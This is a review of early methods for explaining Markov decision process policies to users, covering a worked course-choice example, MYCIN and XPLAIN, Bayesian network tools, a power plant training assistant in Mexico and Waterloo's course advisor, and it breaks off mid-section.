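# Explaining the policies of Markov decision processes to users: the early systems and their limits

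## What a Markov decision process is and why its policy is hard to explain

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions with uncertain results. It specifies the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, the probability of each action's possible results, and how good those results are. Software can use the model to compute the best action in every situation it covers. Researchers have applied MDPs to problems such as running a factory, controlling a robot and advising students on their courses.

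The computation produces an action and a number, but no reason that a user could follow. From about 2005, several research groups built programs that derived reasons from the model itself. They built them for power plant operators, students choosing courses, carers of people with dementia and people who work with robots. Their methods varied a good deal. One program identified the single variable that mattered most at that moment, while another listed the smallest set of reasons that together prove an action is best.

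### States, actions, rewards and policies

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including everything that bears on the decision. In each state, the agent (the person or program making the decisions) chooses an *action*, and the process moves to a new state, partly by chance. For every state s and action a, the model specifies the *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each possible next state s′. It also specifies a *reward* R(s, a), a number for how good it is to take action a in state s.

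The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Most work on explanation also assumes, as Dearden and Boutilier do in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, that the agent cannot predict the result of an action with certainty but can see the result once it has happened. If the agent must instead estimate the state from observations, the model is a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), which is much harder to solve. When Dearden and Boutilier wrote, in the 1990s, special-purpose programs could often handle fully observable MDPs with hundreds of thousands of states, but had trouble with POMDPs with twenty.

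A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. Unlike an everyday plan, which is a list of steps, a policy also specifies an action for whatever might go wrong along the way.

Because rewards arrive at different times, modellers usually multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step until it arrives. A reward of 10 three steps away then counts as 10 × γ³. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, mention an equivalent reading that is easier to picture, in which the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95, the process has a 5 per cent chance of stopping after each step.

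The *value* V(s) of a policy is the expected total reward, discounted in this way, for an agent who starts in state s and follows the policy. Bellman's equation expresses it by splitting off the first step:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the present action plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads. The *Q-value* is the same quantity for an agent who takes some given action a now, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows the policy from the next step on:

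Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

An *optimal policy* has the highest possible value in every state. Under such a policy, V(s) equals the largest Q-value in s, and the policy recommends the action with that Q-value. Value iteration, a standard way to find an optimal policy, starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly updates the values using this relation until they converge.

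Real problems have too many states to list one at a time, so a *factored MDP* describes states using named variables, such as a grade or a water level. This description is compact, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion combinations, and Dearden and Boutilier single out this growth as the main obstacle to computing policies. The named variables help with explanation because explanations can be worded in terms of them. Khan and colleagues explicitly assume that the designer has given the variables meaningful names.

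In a factored model, a *scenario* is the set of all states in which some chosen variables have given values, such as all states in which the student has passed a certain course. The total reward is often the sum of separate parts, called *reward variables*, each of which depends on only a few variables.

### Two terms and two courses

In this invented example, a student has two terms left and takes one course in each, either Basics or Advanced. The student passes Basics with probability 0.9. Theَ probability of passing Advanced is 0.8 if the student has already passed Basics and 0.3 if not. At the end, a pass in Advanced is worth 10 and a pass in Basics is worth 4, with no discounting (γ = 1). Retaking a passed course changes nothing.

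Three variables describe the state: whether the student has passed Basics, whether they have passed Advanced, and how many terms remain. Each course has one reward variable. The problem is to decide which course the student should take first.

The calculation starts with the second term and works backwards. A student who has passed Basics should go on to Advanced, for an expected total of 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 12. A student who has failed Basics can try Advanced anyway, which is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, or retake Basics, which is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Retaking is better, so the Q-value of taking Basics first is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 11.16.

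If the student takes Advanced first instead, they pass with probability 0.3. They then take Basics, for an expected total of 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6. With probability 0.7 they fail, and the best next course is again Basics, worth 3.6. The Q-value of taking Advanced first is therefore 0.3 × 13.6 + 0.7 × 3.6 = 6.6, well below that of taking Basics first.

The same values come out of a different calculation, and this one lends itself much better to explanation. The *occupancy frequency* λ(s) of a state is the expected number of visits to it under a policy, with later visits discounted. For a process that starts in s₀, the frequencies satisfy

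λ(s′) = δ(s′, s₀) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · λ(s)

where the sum runs over all states s, and δ is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. A state collects visits from the start, if the process starts there, and from every state that can lead to it. The value of the policy is then each state's frequency times its reward, added up:

V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) · R(s, π(s))

In the course example all the reward comes at the end, so only the four possible final results count.

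| Result after two terms | Reward | Frequency, Basics first | Frequency, Advanced first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both courses passed | 14 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Only Advanced passed | 10 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Only Basics passed | 4 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Neither passed | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The frequency of a scenario is the sum of the frequencies of its states. For a student who starts with Basics, the scenario "Advanced passed at the end" has frequency 0.72, and "Basics passed at the end" has frequency 0.72 + 0.27 = 0.99. The value is 0.72 × 10 + 0.99 × 4 = 11.16, as before. For a student who starts with Advanced, the two frequencies are 0.30 and 0.90, so the value is 0.30 × 10 + 0.90 × 4 = 6.6.

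Here the frequencies are ordinary probabilities because the student reaches the end only once. In a process that can return to a state repeatedly, a frequency can exceed 1. For example, with γ = 0.95 and no fixed end, a state that the agent never leaves has a frequency of 20.

Sorting the value by scenario also shows where the advantage of taking Basics first comes from. Of the 4.56 difference, 4.2 comes from the higher chance of passing Advanced and only 0.36 from the higher chance of passing Basics. A student could use this breakdown, but nobody could guess it from the figure 11.16 alone.

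### Why "it maximises expected reward" is a poor answer

A student who asks why Basics should come first could get the answer that this choice maximises expected reward. This is true, but it is true of every optimal action in every MDP, because an optimal action is defined as one with the highest expected reward. Khan, Poupart and Black concede in *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs* that this answer is always available and may not give the user much information.

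Including the numbers in an explanation is of limited help, because it is unclear what 11.16 measures. Rewards in an MDP seldom stand for money or hours. They mostly record which states the designer prefers, and their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying both rewards by 100 changes the comparison from 11.16 against 6.6 to 1,116 against 660. Adding 50 to every final result instead makes it 61.16 against 56.6, so the two options look nearly equal. The best policy is the same in all three versions.

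A policy is also hard to explain because an action's consequences may come much later. The figure of 0.99 for Basics holds only if a student who fails it retakes it in the second term, a decision the student has not yet faced and may not have thought about. Any Q-value depends on such later decisions. Two terms with two courses are still few enough to draw as a tree, but each further term multiplies the branches by up to four (two choices with two results each), so ten terms could produce about a million paths. Khan and colleagues remark that people also find it hard to estimate the probability of an event several steps away.

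### Rule traces and justifications

Computer scientists had been working on explanation for decades before anyone tried to explain MDPs. They began with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's advice. The best-known early example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections.

MYCIN's knowledge consisted of rules. Under one rule, an organism was *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8, if it was a gram-negative coccus. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program turned such rules into explanations. When it asked the doctor a question during a consultation, the doctor could type WHY. In their sample session, the program asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. In reply to WHY, it printed the rule it was trying to apply: the organism was already known to be a gram-negative rod of a certain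 type, and if the infection did not come from the hospital, there was strong evidence that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria. After a second WHY, it printed the next rule in the chain, which used the family to identify the organism. If the doctor typed HOW and the number of a clause, the program showed the evidence for that clause, which was sometimes another rule and once the doctor's own answer to an earlier question.

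All this depended on a record of the goals the program had pursued and the rules it had tried for each. The designers had built the rules from 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so translation into readable text was automatic. Scott and colleagues reason that if the rules adequately show why the program acted, printing them can serve as the explanation.

An MDP has no such rules to print. Khan, Poupart and Black point out in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that the choice of an optimal action draws on the entire transition and reward functions at once. One could print a trace of value iteration, but it would consist of column after column of gradually changing numbers. They add that the trace would be the wrong thing to inspect even if it were readable. A doctor who read MYCIN's rules was checking medical claims, whereas the steps of an MDP computation rely on the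 laws of probability and the principle of maximum expected utility, which no expert needs to verify. The probabilities and rewards that somebody typed in, however, may well be wrong.

Traces had also drawn criticism within expert systems research. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, objected that they show what a program did but not why it was reasonable. An expert system can perform well with no representation of the reasoning behind its rules, just as a cook can follow a recipe and bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. His test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Its older version could report that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if a patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not that high calcium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. It also included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a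 condition to an internal list, that were more likely to confuse a doctor than to help.

Swartout's remedy was the XPLAIN system, in which a second program, an automatic programmer, wrote the adviser from two stores of knowledge. The domain model held textbook facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace. The other store held principles of practice, such as giving less of a drug to a patient with a condition that adds to its dangers. The automatic programmer recorded each step as it combined the two into working code, and the explanations came from that record. A doctor who asked why the adviser needed the potassium level was told that low potassium and digitalis push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm, so the adviser lowers the dose when potassium is low.

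XPLAIN's explanations are better than MYCIN's, and in one respect better than anything one can extract from an MDP alone. The course model contains the numbers 0.8 and 0.3 but not the reason why passing Basics helps with Advanced. XPLAIN could give reasons of that kind because someone had written them down, in addition to the knowledge the program needed to give advice. Khan and colleagues wanted a method that required no extra knowledge from the designer. They accept that, as a result, they can argue that an action is best given the probabilities and rewards but cannot justify the probabilities and rewards themselves.

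### Explaining probabilities and decisions

During the 1980s researchers found that MYCIN's way of handling uncertainty was inconsistent, and many turned to *Bayesian networks*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. After some variables have been observed, a program can compute the probabilities of the rest. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, by Lacave and Díez, says that this reasoning is harder to explain than reasoning with rules, because it computes what one ought to believe and does not imitate how an expert thinks, as rules try to.

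Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (a 1990 paper posted online later), started from how people handle such problems without a computer. They asked subjects to think aloud about a man who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat. He sees small paw-prints, and later hears a small dog bark next door. Some subjects traced the effect of each clue from one fact to the next. They reasoned that the barking suggests a dog, which accounts for the paw-prints. This makes a cat, and so an allergy, less likely and a cold more likely. More often, subjects made up short causal stories that fitted the evidence and compared how likely the stories were.

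Henrion and Druzdzel's program, QIQ, produced text in the second way. Given only that Harry had sneezed, it compared the story "cold and no cat" (probability 0.47) with "no cold, and a cat causing allergy" (0.48), listed what made each more or less likely, and reported that a cold was slightly more likely than not, at 0.52. It could express probabilities in phrases such as "fairly unlikely", with the figures alongside for readers who wanted them. The number of possible stories grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables, so the program printed only the most probable ones and grouped the rest together.

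In related work, *Qualitative Verbal Explanations in Bayesian Belief Networks* by Druzdzel generated verbal descriptions of a network's structure and of how its variables interact. Khan and colleagues credit him with dispelling the notion that probabilistic systems cannot be explained. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* by Chajewska and Halpern (1997) used ideas about causality to define what makes one explanation better than another.

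Harry wants to know whether he has a cold, but the student wants to know what to do, and the outcome depends on choices not yet made. A Bayesian network by itself has no actions or rewards. However, Henrion and Druzdzel suggest that in decision problems a program might select stories by expected utility rather than by probability alone. An unlikely story in which a patient dies may deserve mention more than a likely one in which little happens. Selecting stories this way is similar to multiplying frequency by reward.

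Explanations of actual decisions also existed. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, noted that it was difficult for programs to explain such advice without mathematics, although human decision analysts do so using decision trees. Their approach was for a program to use the tree in the same way and explain in words how one option outweighs another. This suits a problem whose tree fits on a page, but not one whose tree has a million paths.

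The most developed tool of this kind was Elvira, a public software package from several Spanish universities. It handled *influence diagrams*, which are Bayesian networks with added nodes for decisions and for the utility of the results. Luque and Díez, in *Decision analysis with influence diagrams using Elvira's explanation facilities*, demonstrate it on a small medical problem with a disease, a test and a treatment. Elvira colours each arrow by the direction of its influence. The arrow from the disease to a positive test result is red, because the disease makes that result more likely. The arrow from the disease to quality of life is blue, because the disease lowers it. The arrow from treatment to quality of life is purple, because treatment helps the sick and harms the healthy. Bars in the nodes show probabilities and expected utilities, and change as the user enters findings. A positive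 test raises the probability of disease to 0.70 and lowers the expected utility to 81.05.

Elvira could also answer questions about recommendations that a user would not have made. Luque and Díez describe a medical expert who wondered why their model recommended against a certain test. They could not simply enter a positive result to see what followed, because under the best policy nobody would be tested. So they extended Elvira to let the user impose a policy, in this case testing everyone, and recompute the rest. This showed that even after a positive result, the disease was still too improbable to justify treatment. The test was pointless because its result could not change what the doctor did next. In MDP terms, this compares the recommended action with an alternative by following the consequences of each.

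Khan and colleagues give two reasons why Elvira's explanations would not work for MDPs. The first is that they present the utilities of different actions as graphs and numbers, which requires a background in decision analysis, while Khan and colleagues were writing for people who know nothing of utility theory. This objection seems fair, and Luque and Díez partly concede it when they report that most physicians know decision trees but very few have heard of influence diagrams. The second is that the state spaces of MDPs are often too large for graphical methods. A standard influence diagram also has a separate node for every decision, in order, which is manageable for a test followed by a treatment, but a task with a hundred steps would need a hundred decision nodes.

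### Users who need reasons and designers who need to find errors

Two kinds of people may want an explanation of an MDP's policy, and they need different things from it. One is the user, who has to decide whether to act on the advice. According to Lacave and Díez, an experiment in the MYCIN project showed that physicians are very reluctant to accept a machine's advice if they do not understand how it was reached. Khan and colleagues write that users of MDPs have to trust the policy blindly, without knowing which factors went into it.

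The other is the designer, who has to decide whether the model is right. Khan and colleagues report that designers adjusted one parameter after another until the output looked acceptable, but still could not verify that the policy met their requirements. Good output is weak evidence that a model is right. Lacave and Díez warn that a system can accidentally reach a correct answer through an incorrect argument, and that someone who sees only the answers will miss the error.

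One explanation might often serve both the designer and the student, but an explanation that helps the designer find an error in the model can mislead the student. In the course example, suppose the designer accidentally swaps the two probabilities for Advanced, so that a student passes with probability 0.3 after Basics and 0.8 without it. The best policy now starts with Advanced, at a value of 12.48 against 7.1 for Basics first. An honest explanation would be that this choice leads to a pass in Advanced with frequency 0.96, far more often than the alternative. This follows correctly from the model. A designer who reads it has a good chance of spotting the mistake, because nobody expects students to do better in an advanced course by skipping the introduction. A first-year student, who has less to go on, may find it convincing and sign up for the wrong course.

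## Power plant operators: an explanation built on one variable

Like the first-year student, a trainee in a power plant control room doesn't have enough experience to judge the advice they get. From about 2005 to 2009, Francisco Elizalde, Enrique Sucar, Alberto Reyes and several colleagues in Mexico worked on one of the earliest systems to explain an MDP's advice to such people. They built a training assistant and connected it to a plant simulator. When a trainee made a mistake, the screen showed the correct action, a short reason for it, and a diagram of the plant with one variable highlighted.

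Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues argue in *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation* that experienced operators need this training as well as new ones. In an emergency, an operator must take in a lot of information, find the source of the problem and act quickly. Novices may not know the right response, and experienced operators may have forgotten it because emergencies are rare.

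### The steam drum and its model

The assistant covered one part of a combined cycle plant, which generates electricity with two turbines. The first is a gas turbine, and its hot exhaust boils water to make steam for the second. The steam collects at high pressure in a tank called the steam drum. The feedwater valve controls how much water flows into the drum, and the main steam valve controls how much steam flows out to the second turbine.

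An automatic controller normally operates the feedwater valve. Reyes, Spaan and Sucar, in *An Intelligent Assistant for Power Plants based on Factored MDPs*, describe a case in which the controller does the wrong thing. If the electrical load on the generator suddenly drops, water surges into the drum and the level rises. The controller responds to the high level by closing the valve, although the drum needs more water. The few decisions that modern plants leave to their operators are of this kind.

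Elizalde and his co-workers described the plant with four state variables: drum pressure, main steam flow, feedwater flow and electricity generated. In their training scenario, the drum level has become unstable and the trainee must use the valves to return it to a safe state. The drum level is not one of the four variables, so the system could not select it as the one that mattered in an explanation.

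The recommendations came from a planner that Reyes and others had developed, part of a recommender system called AsistO for the same section of the plant (Reyes, Sucar and Morales, 2009). AsistO built its own MDP by trying actions at random in the simulator and recording the resulting states and rewards. From these records it built a decision tree that divided the possible readings into regions with similar rewards, and it treated each region as one state. It then estimated the transition probabilities, computed a policy and looked for regions whose values differed sharply from their neighbours'. It split such a region in two, solved the model again and kept the split only if the policy changed.

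This made the computation much faster. One version had nine actions and a reward for generating as much power as safety allowed. Solving it took 859 seconds with a fine division into 15,200 states and 14 seconds with 40 regions. In a simpler version with five actions, an expert operator judged the policy near-optimal in most regions.

By 2009 trainees were using AsistO's recommendations, but Reyes and colleagues were still developing the module that would explain them. A later book chapter by Reyes and Elizalde, *An Intelligent Assistant for Power Plant Operation and Training*, presents the recommendations and the explanation module together.

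The model also assumes that the operator's instruments show the true state of the plant, so a faulty pressure reading could produce both a wrong recommendation and a wrong explanation for it. Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors are noisy and that some events, such as a sudden loss of load, may not be directly detectable. They planned to move to a POMDP for this reason.

### From a mistake to an explanation

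A training session starts with the simulated plant in an abnormal condition. The assistant uses the optimal policy to derive a plan, a timed sequence of actions that should bring the plant back to its best operating state. It then compares the trainee's actions with this plan. A wrong action, or a right action at the wrong time, counts as an error. Each error triggers an explanation, which depends on the type of error and on whether the trainee is a novice, intermediate or advanced operator. A critical error also ends the session.

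Trainees using the Mexican assistant got explanations without asking, whereas doctors using MYCIN had to type WHY. This suits people who do not yet know that they have misunderstood something. However, a trainee who chose the right action by luck learned nothing about why it was right. The explanations also covered only the correct action, not why the trainee's own choice was worse, which the trainee might well want to know.

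In the first stage of the project, an expert in plant operation wrote all the explanations in advance. The group stored them in a database as "explanation units", and the assistant retrieved the one that matched the current state and the optimal action. Each unit showed the recommended action at the upper left of the screen, a verbal explanation below it, and, on the right, a diagram of the process with the *relevant variable* highlighted. In the example Elizalde and colleagues give, the action is to close the feedwater valve, mainly because the plant is producing no electricity, so the relevant variable is generation.

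The highlighted variable could not have explained the action without the expert's sentence. When the load is lost, a fall in demand for electricity is a reason to let more water into the drum, but in the expert's unit a lack of generation is a reason to shut the water off. The two situations presumably differ in other ways, but a trainee who saw only the word "generation" would not know which way to turn the valve.

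### A test with ten users

The researchers tested the expert's explanations on ten potential users with different amounts of experience in plant operation, divided into two groups. Both groups had to bring the simulated plant from an emergency to its optimal state. Both received suggested actions and were told about errors, but only one group also received explanations. After some training sessions, all ten users faced similar situations without the assistant.

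In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) measured how many trials a person needed to reach the goal without errors. They report a significant difference in favour of the group with explanations. Neither this account nor the one in the workshop paper gives the scores, the size of the difference or the name of a statistical test.

The design is strong because participants worked on the final problems without help, so the test measured what they had learned rather than how well they could follow instructions. Both groups also got the same advice, so the advice alone cannot explain the difference.

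Ten people is a small sample, however. If the groups were equal in size, there were 25 ways to pair a person from one with a person from the other. A standard rank test would reach the usual 5 per cent level only if the person given explanations did better in at least 23 of those pairs. A significant result would therefore mean a large effect, but it could also arise because more of the experienced people happened to be in the group with explanations. The test also cannot show which part of the explanation helped, because that group had a sentence, a diagram and a highlighted variable, and probably spent more time thinking about each mistake.

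The result was still encouraging. But getting explanations from an expert was slow and complicated, and the expert would have to write new ones for every new situation, so the group set out to generate them automatically.

### Two rules for choosing the variable

Elizalde and colleagues began by studying the explanations the expert had written. Each started from the most important variable in the situation. A program that could find this variable in the MDP would have the starting point for its own explanation.

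They proposed two rules, both of which change one variable and keep the rest fixed. Suppose the plant is in state s and X is one of its variables. The *neighbourhood* N(s, X) is the set of states that differ from s only in the value of X. If drum pressure can be low, normal or high and is high in s, the neighbourhood for drum pressure contains two states, one with low pressure and one with normal pressure.

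The *value rule* measures how far the value of the state can move within this neighbourhood:

relevance(X) = max |V(s′) − V(s)|, over all s′ in N(s, X)

The program computes this number for each variable and selects the variable with the largest. The formula in the workshop paper is slightly different and takes the gap between the highest and lowest values that X can produce. For a variable with two possible values, both versions give the same result as long as the comparison includes the current state.

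The *policy rule* ignores values and counts how many of the changes would alter the recommended action:

relevance(X) = number of s′ in N(s, X) for which π*(s′) ≠ π*(s)

Here π* is the optimal policy. The variable with the highest count is the most relevant.

In the course example, a student has passed Basics but not Advanced and has one term left. The best action is to take Advanced, and the state is worth 12. If the student had not passed Basics, the value would be 3.6, a change of 8.4. If the student had already passed Advanced, the value would be 14, a change of only 2. The third variable is the number of terms left. The value would be 13.6 with two terms left and 4 with none, so the largest change is 8. Basics has the highest score, so the explanation would be that the student should take Advanced because they have passed Basics. Any adviser would accept that, although the number of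 terms left scored almost as high.

Under the policy rule, Basics scores 1, because a student who had not passed it should retake it instead. The number of terms scores 0. Advanced could score either 0 or 1. A student who has passed both courses gains nothing from taking either again, so the best action is a tie, and the score depends on which action the software lists first.

Another disadvantage of counting is that it favours variables that the designer has divided finely. A yes-or-no variable can never score more than 1, while a variable with ten levels can score up to 9. Ties are also likely when the scores are small whole numbers. This fits with Elizalde and colleagues' preference for the value rule, which they found gave more specific results, at least in the power plant.

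The value rule can also produce ties. In the workshop paper, the group's program applied the value rule first and used the policy rule only if several variables had the same score.

### From a variable to a text

To turn the relevant variable into an explanation, the program filled in a template modelled on the expert's units, with the same three parts: the action, the diagram and the verbal reason. It took the action from the policy and highlighted the variable in a diagram that the designers had drawn beforehand. The verbal reason required knowledge that the MDP did not contain.

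The group stored this knowledge in *frames*, an established way to represent facts in artificial intelligence. A frame describes one kind of thing and has slots for its attributes. "A kind of" links connect it to more general frames, from which it inherits any attributes it lacks. For example, the feedwater valve and the main steam valve each had a frame with its own details, and both frames inherited from a general frame for control valves.

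Elizalde and colleagues divided the frames into three hierarchies, for actions, components and variables. Links between the hierarchies recorded which actions affect which components and which variables belong to each component. The MDP provided the current state, the best action and the relevant variable, which the program used to find the right frames. The action's frame gave the purpose of the action. The variable's frame gave the reason the variable is important and its relation to a component. The component's frame gave the component's main characteristics and its connection with the action.

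The program also used the links between frames to adjust the level of detail. Advanced operators got a concise text. If the component was the feedwater valve, intermediate users also got information from the frame for control valves, and novices got more general knowledge about valves as well. The program followed the links further up the hierarchy for users who knew less, so it did not have to write three separate explanations.

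Frames should take less work to write than explanation units in a large plant. An expert writing units has to consider one situation after another, and the number of situations grows very fast as variables are added. Frames describe the equipment, and a plant has far fewer valves than possible states. An expert still has to write down what each action is for and why each variable matters.

In the Mexican system, the advice came from a model of rewards and probabilities, while the reasons came from frames that people had written separately, so nothing guaranteed that the two agreed. XPLAIN did not have this weakness, because its advice and explanations came from the same stored knowledge. If an error in the Mexican system's model led the program to recommend closing the feedwater valve when the drum needed water, the program would still look up the frame for that action and print a sensible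 account of the action's purpose. The trainee would have a convincing reason for a wrong action, and a designer who read the text would see no sign of the error.

The frames also had an advantage for training. The group wanted trainees to apply what they had learned to similar situations, which requires understanding valves and steam more than the details of an MDP. An explanation made only of expected rewards would be more faithful to the model, but trainees would learn less about the plant from it.

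### Agreement with the expert

Elizalde and colleagues tested the program's choice of variable against the expert's in ten cases. In some cases the value rule left several variables tied, but the policy rule broke every tie. The program's final choice matched the expert's in all ten.

If the program had picked one of four variables at random, the chance of ten matches would have been about one in a million, so the result was not luck. But random choice is a low standard, and a program that always answered "generation" would also have done well if the expert named generation in most of the cases. The cases all came from one small part of one plant, and the group had designed the method after studying how the expert explained things.

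Elizalde and colleagues also ran a larger comparison on what they call a representative sample of 30 states. They report strong agreement "in general" and describe the value rule's accuracy as very high. This wording suggests that the match was no longer perfect.

Both tests show that the program could find the variable an expert would mention. They do not show that trainees learn from the program's explanations, and the experiment with ten users had tested only the expert's own explanations. The group planned a further study to compare trainees who used the assistant with automatic explanations and trainees who used only the simulator. If the trainees with the assistant did better, the recommendations alone might be the cause, a possibility that the first experiment had dealt with.

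### What matters in a state and why an action is best

A deeper problem with the value rule is that its formula does not include the action. The rule compares how good the present state is with how good other states would be, so it identifies what the student's or the plant's prospects depend on. But the trainee wants to know why one action is better than another, and the reason may involve a different variable.

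In the course example, the two differ at the first decision, when the student has passed nothing and has two terms left. This state has a value of 11.16, and the best action is to take Basics.

| Change to the state | New value | Change in value | Best course after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics already passed | 13.60 | 2.44 | Advanced |
| Advanced already passed | 13.96 | 2.80 | Basics |
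| One term left | 3.60 | 7.56 | Basics |
| No terms left | 0 | 11.16 | None |

The number of terms has by far the largest effect on the value, so the program would give the two remaining terms as the reason to take Basics. This is a poor reason, since Basics would also be the best choice with only one term left. If the designer excluded the number of terms from the comparison, the rule would select Advanced, and the reason given would be that the student has not passed Advanced. That does not explain the choice either, because a student who had passed Advanced should still take Basics next. The recommendation would change only if the student had already passed Basics, and this variable has the smallest effect on the value.

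The policy rule gets this case right, giving Basics a score of 1 and the other variables 0. But the combined method uses the policy rule only when the value rule produces a tie, which it does not do here.

The value rule probably matched the expert so well because controlling a plant differs from choosing courses. An operator mostly tries to bring readings back within safe limits. The reading that is furthest outside them usually harms the plant's prospects most, and is often also the reason for the next action. None of the four plant variables affects every option at once, as the number of terms left does when choosing courses.

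A later experiment tested the method on a different task. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022) showed 189 people in the United States and Canada three short clips of a simulated car on a motorway, controlled by an MDP policy. After an action such as a lane change, each person ranked seven explanations of it. Four came from the researchers' own method, which looks for sets of variables that cause an action in a formal sense. The other three came from earlier methods, including that of Elizalde's group.

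People ranked the Elizalde explanations third, behind two of the four causal kinds, one that cited features of the current state and one that cited the value of future states. The Elizalde explanations ranked above the other two causal kinds, which cited rewards and probabilities, and above both of the other earlier methods. This is a respectable result for such a simple rule, and it suggests that people like explanations that cite the current situation. The study measured preference, not understanding. It also used the same sentence pattern for every explanation, so it did not test the diagrams and frames of the original system.

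Nashed, Goldman and colleagues also give an example of the method at its worst. The car moved to the right, and the method's explanation was that it had been in the left lane. That is true, and a car in the rightmost lane could not have moved right, but it hardly explains the decision. The causal explanation added that the car would have hit something in the left lane in about two seconds and that the right lane was empty. Switching to the policy rule might not have helped, because a car in another lane could well have needed a different action. A method that reports one variable cannot give all three facts that the useful explanation needed.

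Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, raise another objection to the value rule. The rule compares the current state with others that the agent may be unable to reach from it. A student who has passed Basics, for instance, cannot go back to not having passed it. On its own, this is a minor fault, because people often explain an action by what they would have done if the past had been different, and "if you had not passed Basics, you should retake it" is a good thing to tell a student.

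The objection is stronger if the imagined state could never occur. A turbine cannot keep generating at full power without steam flow, but changing only the steam flow may produce that combination. AsistO learned its model by random exploration, and Reyes and colleagues mention areas that the exploration never reached. If the changed state falls in such an area, its value is based on little or no data, and a large difference in value may be an error in the model.

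### One variable and one step

Khan and colleagues at Waterloo in Canada, who were developing their own method for explaining MDPs at the same time, made two criticisms. They write that, unlike Elizalde's group, they do not restrict themselves to a single relevant variable, and that they consider the effects of an action beyond one time step. They had made both points in almost the same words in their 2008 workshop paper.

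The second criticism does not apply to the 2008 value rule. A state's value includes later rewards, so a comparison of values covers the same horizon as the MDP. If the student has already passed Basics, the value of the first state rises from 11.16 to 13.6. That increase reflects two terms of courses, including a second attempt at Advanced if the first one fails.

The criticism seems to have been aimed at an earlier version of the method. In their 2009 paper, Khan and colleagues cite work that Elizalde's group published in 2007, and describe its relevant variable as the one that the action affects most. Such a rule would indeed consider only one step ahead. For a student about to take Basics, it would select the variable for whether they have passed Basics, without considering how passing helps later. But Elizalde and colleagues describe their 2007 method as a search for the variable with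 the biggest impact on the utility in the current state. The two groups' 2008 papers appeared at the same workshop, so the Waterloo group was very unlikely to have been responding to the final rules.

Even so, the complaint has some merit when applied to what the user reads. The program's calculation includes future outcomes, but its explanation gives only a variable of the present state. The student who should start with Basics would learn nothing from it about the later terms. Most of the advantage of starting with Basics is a better chance of passing Advanced by the end, which cannot be expressed by any variable of the present state.

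The criticism about a single variable applies to every version. One variable is easy to read and highlight in a diagram, which is valuable in an emergency. But the program always reports only one, whether that variable accounts for nearly everything or scores barely higher than the next. In the student's last term, Basics scored 8.4 and the number of terms scored 8, but the explanation would have mentioned only Basics.

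## Course advice at Waterloo: the fewest reasons that prove an action best

Khan, Poupart and Black's program advised computer science students at the University of Waterloo on which electives to take. It gave only as many reasons as it needed to show that a recommendation was the best available, so the number varied with the decision. They called the result a *minimal sufficient explanation*. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) credits them with introducing the idea, which other researchers later adapted for programs that learn by trial and error.

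Their first version, in 2008, instead ranked explanations by how convincing they ought to be, and it could produce a persuasive argument for the wrong choice.

### Six electives in three terms

A student in the model has three terms left and takes two electives in each. There are seven electives in three subject areas, so the program chooses among 21 pairs. The student has to pass six electives and cover all three areas. *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Khan, 2013) describes a state by the student's grade in each of the seven electives and four core courses, which can be good, pass, fail or not taken, and by the student's overall average, the number of courses completed, the areas covered and the terms left. The grades alone allow more than four million combinations, and the full model has 117.4 million states.

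Each of the two requirements has its own reward variable, which is high if the student has met the requirement and low if not. Both variables count only at the end of the third term, because otherwise a student who covered the three areas early would collect the reward again every term. The model does not discount future rewards.

In 2008 Khan and colleagues set the transition probabilities by hand. By 2009 they had estimated them from several years of records for about 14,000 undergraduates. The chance of each grade in a new course depends on the student's overall average and grades in the course's prerequisites.

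Students need six electives and take only two in each of three terms, so a student who fails one can no longer reach six. After that, the program can only help them cover the required areas.

### The 2008 version: templates in order of persuasiveness

The 2008 program looked for what Khan and colleagues call *preferred scenarios*, which are scenarios with a high reward, such as "all three areas covered at the end". For each pair of courses it computed the probability L of ever reaching a given preferred scenario G:

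L(s, a) = P(G | s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · L(s′, π(s′))

The sum runs over the states s′ outside G. In words, the student either reaches the scenario at once or moves to another state and reaches the scenario later by following the policy. With only three academic terms to consider and γ = 1, the calculation takes three rounds.

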